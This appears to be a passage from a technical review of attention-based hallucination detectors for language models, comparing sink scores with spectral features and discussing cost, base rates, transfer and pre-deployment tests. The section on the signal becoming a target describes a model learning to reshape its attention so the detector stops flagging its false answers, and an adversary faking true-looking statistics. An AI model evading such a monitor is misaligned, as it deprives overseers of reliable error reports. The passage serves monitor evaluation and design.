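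An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning, often the marker at the start of the text. The 2026 detector, SinkProbe, feeds the highest sink scores from each head into a logistic regression. Across four models and seven datasets, it had a higher AUC than the Laplacian eigenvalues in 26 of 28 cases, by about 0.02 on average. It was the best attention-based method in 23 cases, usually by around 1%. These margins are often smaller than the variation between test runs, but they show that the Laplacian adds nothing here.

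When Binkowski and colleagues made the regression use as few sink scores as possible, it kept only 1% to 4% of them. The top sink in each head was almost always in the prompt, while lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, especially for mathematics. The researchers stress that the scores correlate with hallucinations but may not cause them.

This derivation does not apply directly to Noël's and Khazem's detectors because they average attention in both directions. That fills in the entries above the diagonal, so the eigenvalues are no longer the diagonal entries. Sinks probably still affect the eigenvalues, because a token that receives attention from across the sequence becomes a hub in the undirected graph. Training the same classifier on sink scores instead of spectral features would show how much the spectrum adds beyond sinks.

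Sink scores are also faster to compute, because they require only column averages. Finding all the eigenvalues of an undirected graph takes time that grows with the cube of the text's length. Khazem reports about 12 milliseconds per layer for texts of up to 512 tokens, so a text eight times as long would take about 6 seconds per layer. Approximate methods are faster, and Noël estimates 10 to 50 milliseconds for a short tool call.

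Both approaches need the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention never store in full. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the attention matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take up 34 gigabytes, about twice as much as the model itself. A program can discard each layer's matrices after summarizing them, but fast monitoring would still need specialized code. Token probabilities, by contrast, are available as soon as the model produces a token.

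### When failures are rare

In Noël's main tests, about one call in five was faulty. In a well-functioning product, failures might be much rarer, and this greatly changes how often an alert is right. If a share $\pi$ of cases are failures, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of normal cases, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

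Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of normal cases. If 1% of 10,000 cases are failures, the detector catches 90 of the 100 failures and flags 495 of the 9,900 normal cases. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or 15%, correspond to actual failures.

The table compares this detector with Noël's best one for Mistral, which caught 82% of faulty calls and wrongly flagged about 14% of valid ones.

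| Share of cases that are failures | Alerts that are right, 90% caught and 5% false alarms | Alerts that are right, Noël's detector for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 59% |
| 5% | 49% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% |

AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common failures are. A high failure rate can also make a detector look precise. For example, 61% of Llama's financial tool calls were faulty, and 81% of the alerts from one combination of features were correct, but that combination also flagged about a third of the valid calls.

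A detector with many false alarms can still save work if each alert leads only to a quick second check. In the first example, checking the 585 flagged cases instead of all 10,000 still finds 90% of the failures. But if each alert stops an agent or calls a person, the false-alarm rate has to be much lower. When 1% of cases are failures, the rate must be no higher than 0.9% for at least half of the alerts to be right.

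### New models and new tasks

Unless a detector keeps working when developers update the model, they have to recalibrate it each time. Noël found that thresholds do not transfer between models or between very different sets of tools, and recommends setting them again with 50 to 100 labelled calls. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 random calls would contain one failure on average, so developers would have to collect or create more failures.

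The 2025 Laplacian detector cannot be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads, because its regression takes a fixed list of features. It still works on new questions for the same model, but somewhat less accurately. All the attention-based methods in that study transferred poorly to and from TruthfulQA, possibly because that dataset is small and unbalanced.

Khazem reports much better transfer. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B and applied to five other models without retraining had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85 on each, averaged over the six datasets. These scores are surprisingly high, because a classifier normally does best on the model it learned from. On competition mathematics, the transferred classifier averaged 0.84, while classifiers trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.68. Transfer also did better on four of the other five datasets. In addition, Llama's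 2,880 features have no direct counterpart in a model with a different number of layers, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers to Llama's 32. Other researchers should reproduce this result before anyone relies on it.

### When the signal becomes a target

A graph measure that merely accompanies good performance is easy to game, because training can change the measure without changing performance. Rescaling some of a network's neurons could alone improve a hub-based score, and Filan and colleagues made networks more modular without making them more accurate.

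Hallucination detectors carry the same risk. If developers penalized a model whenever the detector raised an alert, the model might learn to make fewer false statements, or it might learn to spread its attention differently while making just as many. Khazem warns that someone with access to a model's internals could give false answers the spectral statistics of true ones. He expects the full set of features to be harder to fool than the version without training.

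Choosing models by their scores has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours models whose errors the detector misses. Developers can reduce both problems by keeping the signal out of training and checking a random sample of unflagged outputs.

### Tests to pass before use

Developers could require a graph measure to pass the following tests before they rely on it:

1. Researchers choose the graph, layer, direction and threshold on one set of data and report results on another.
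2. The measure improves predictions when they add it to the simpler rival, with the same labelled examples available to both. During training, the rival is held-out loss, and for error detection it is a classifier that uses token probabilities.
3. It does better than node totals from the same graph, such as sink scores. Otherwise the totals are the better choice.
4. It works on model families and tasks that played no part in its design. Reports should include the worst case as well as the average.
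5. Its false-alarm rate is low enough for the expected failure rate. This takes a lot of data: even if a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 normal cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%.
6. A warning about training comes early enough to act on, and stays silent in runs where nothing unusual happens.
7. The benefit justifies the full cost, including labels, recalibration and slower attention code.
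8. When researchers deliberately train a model to avoid alerts, its errors become rarer along with the alerts. If only the alerts become rarer, developers should never use the measure as a training target.
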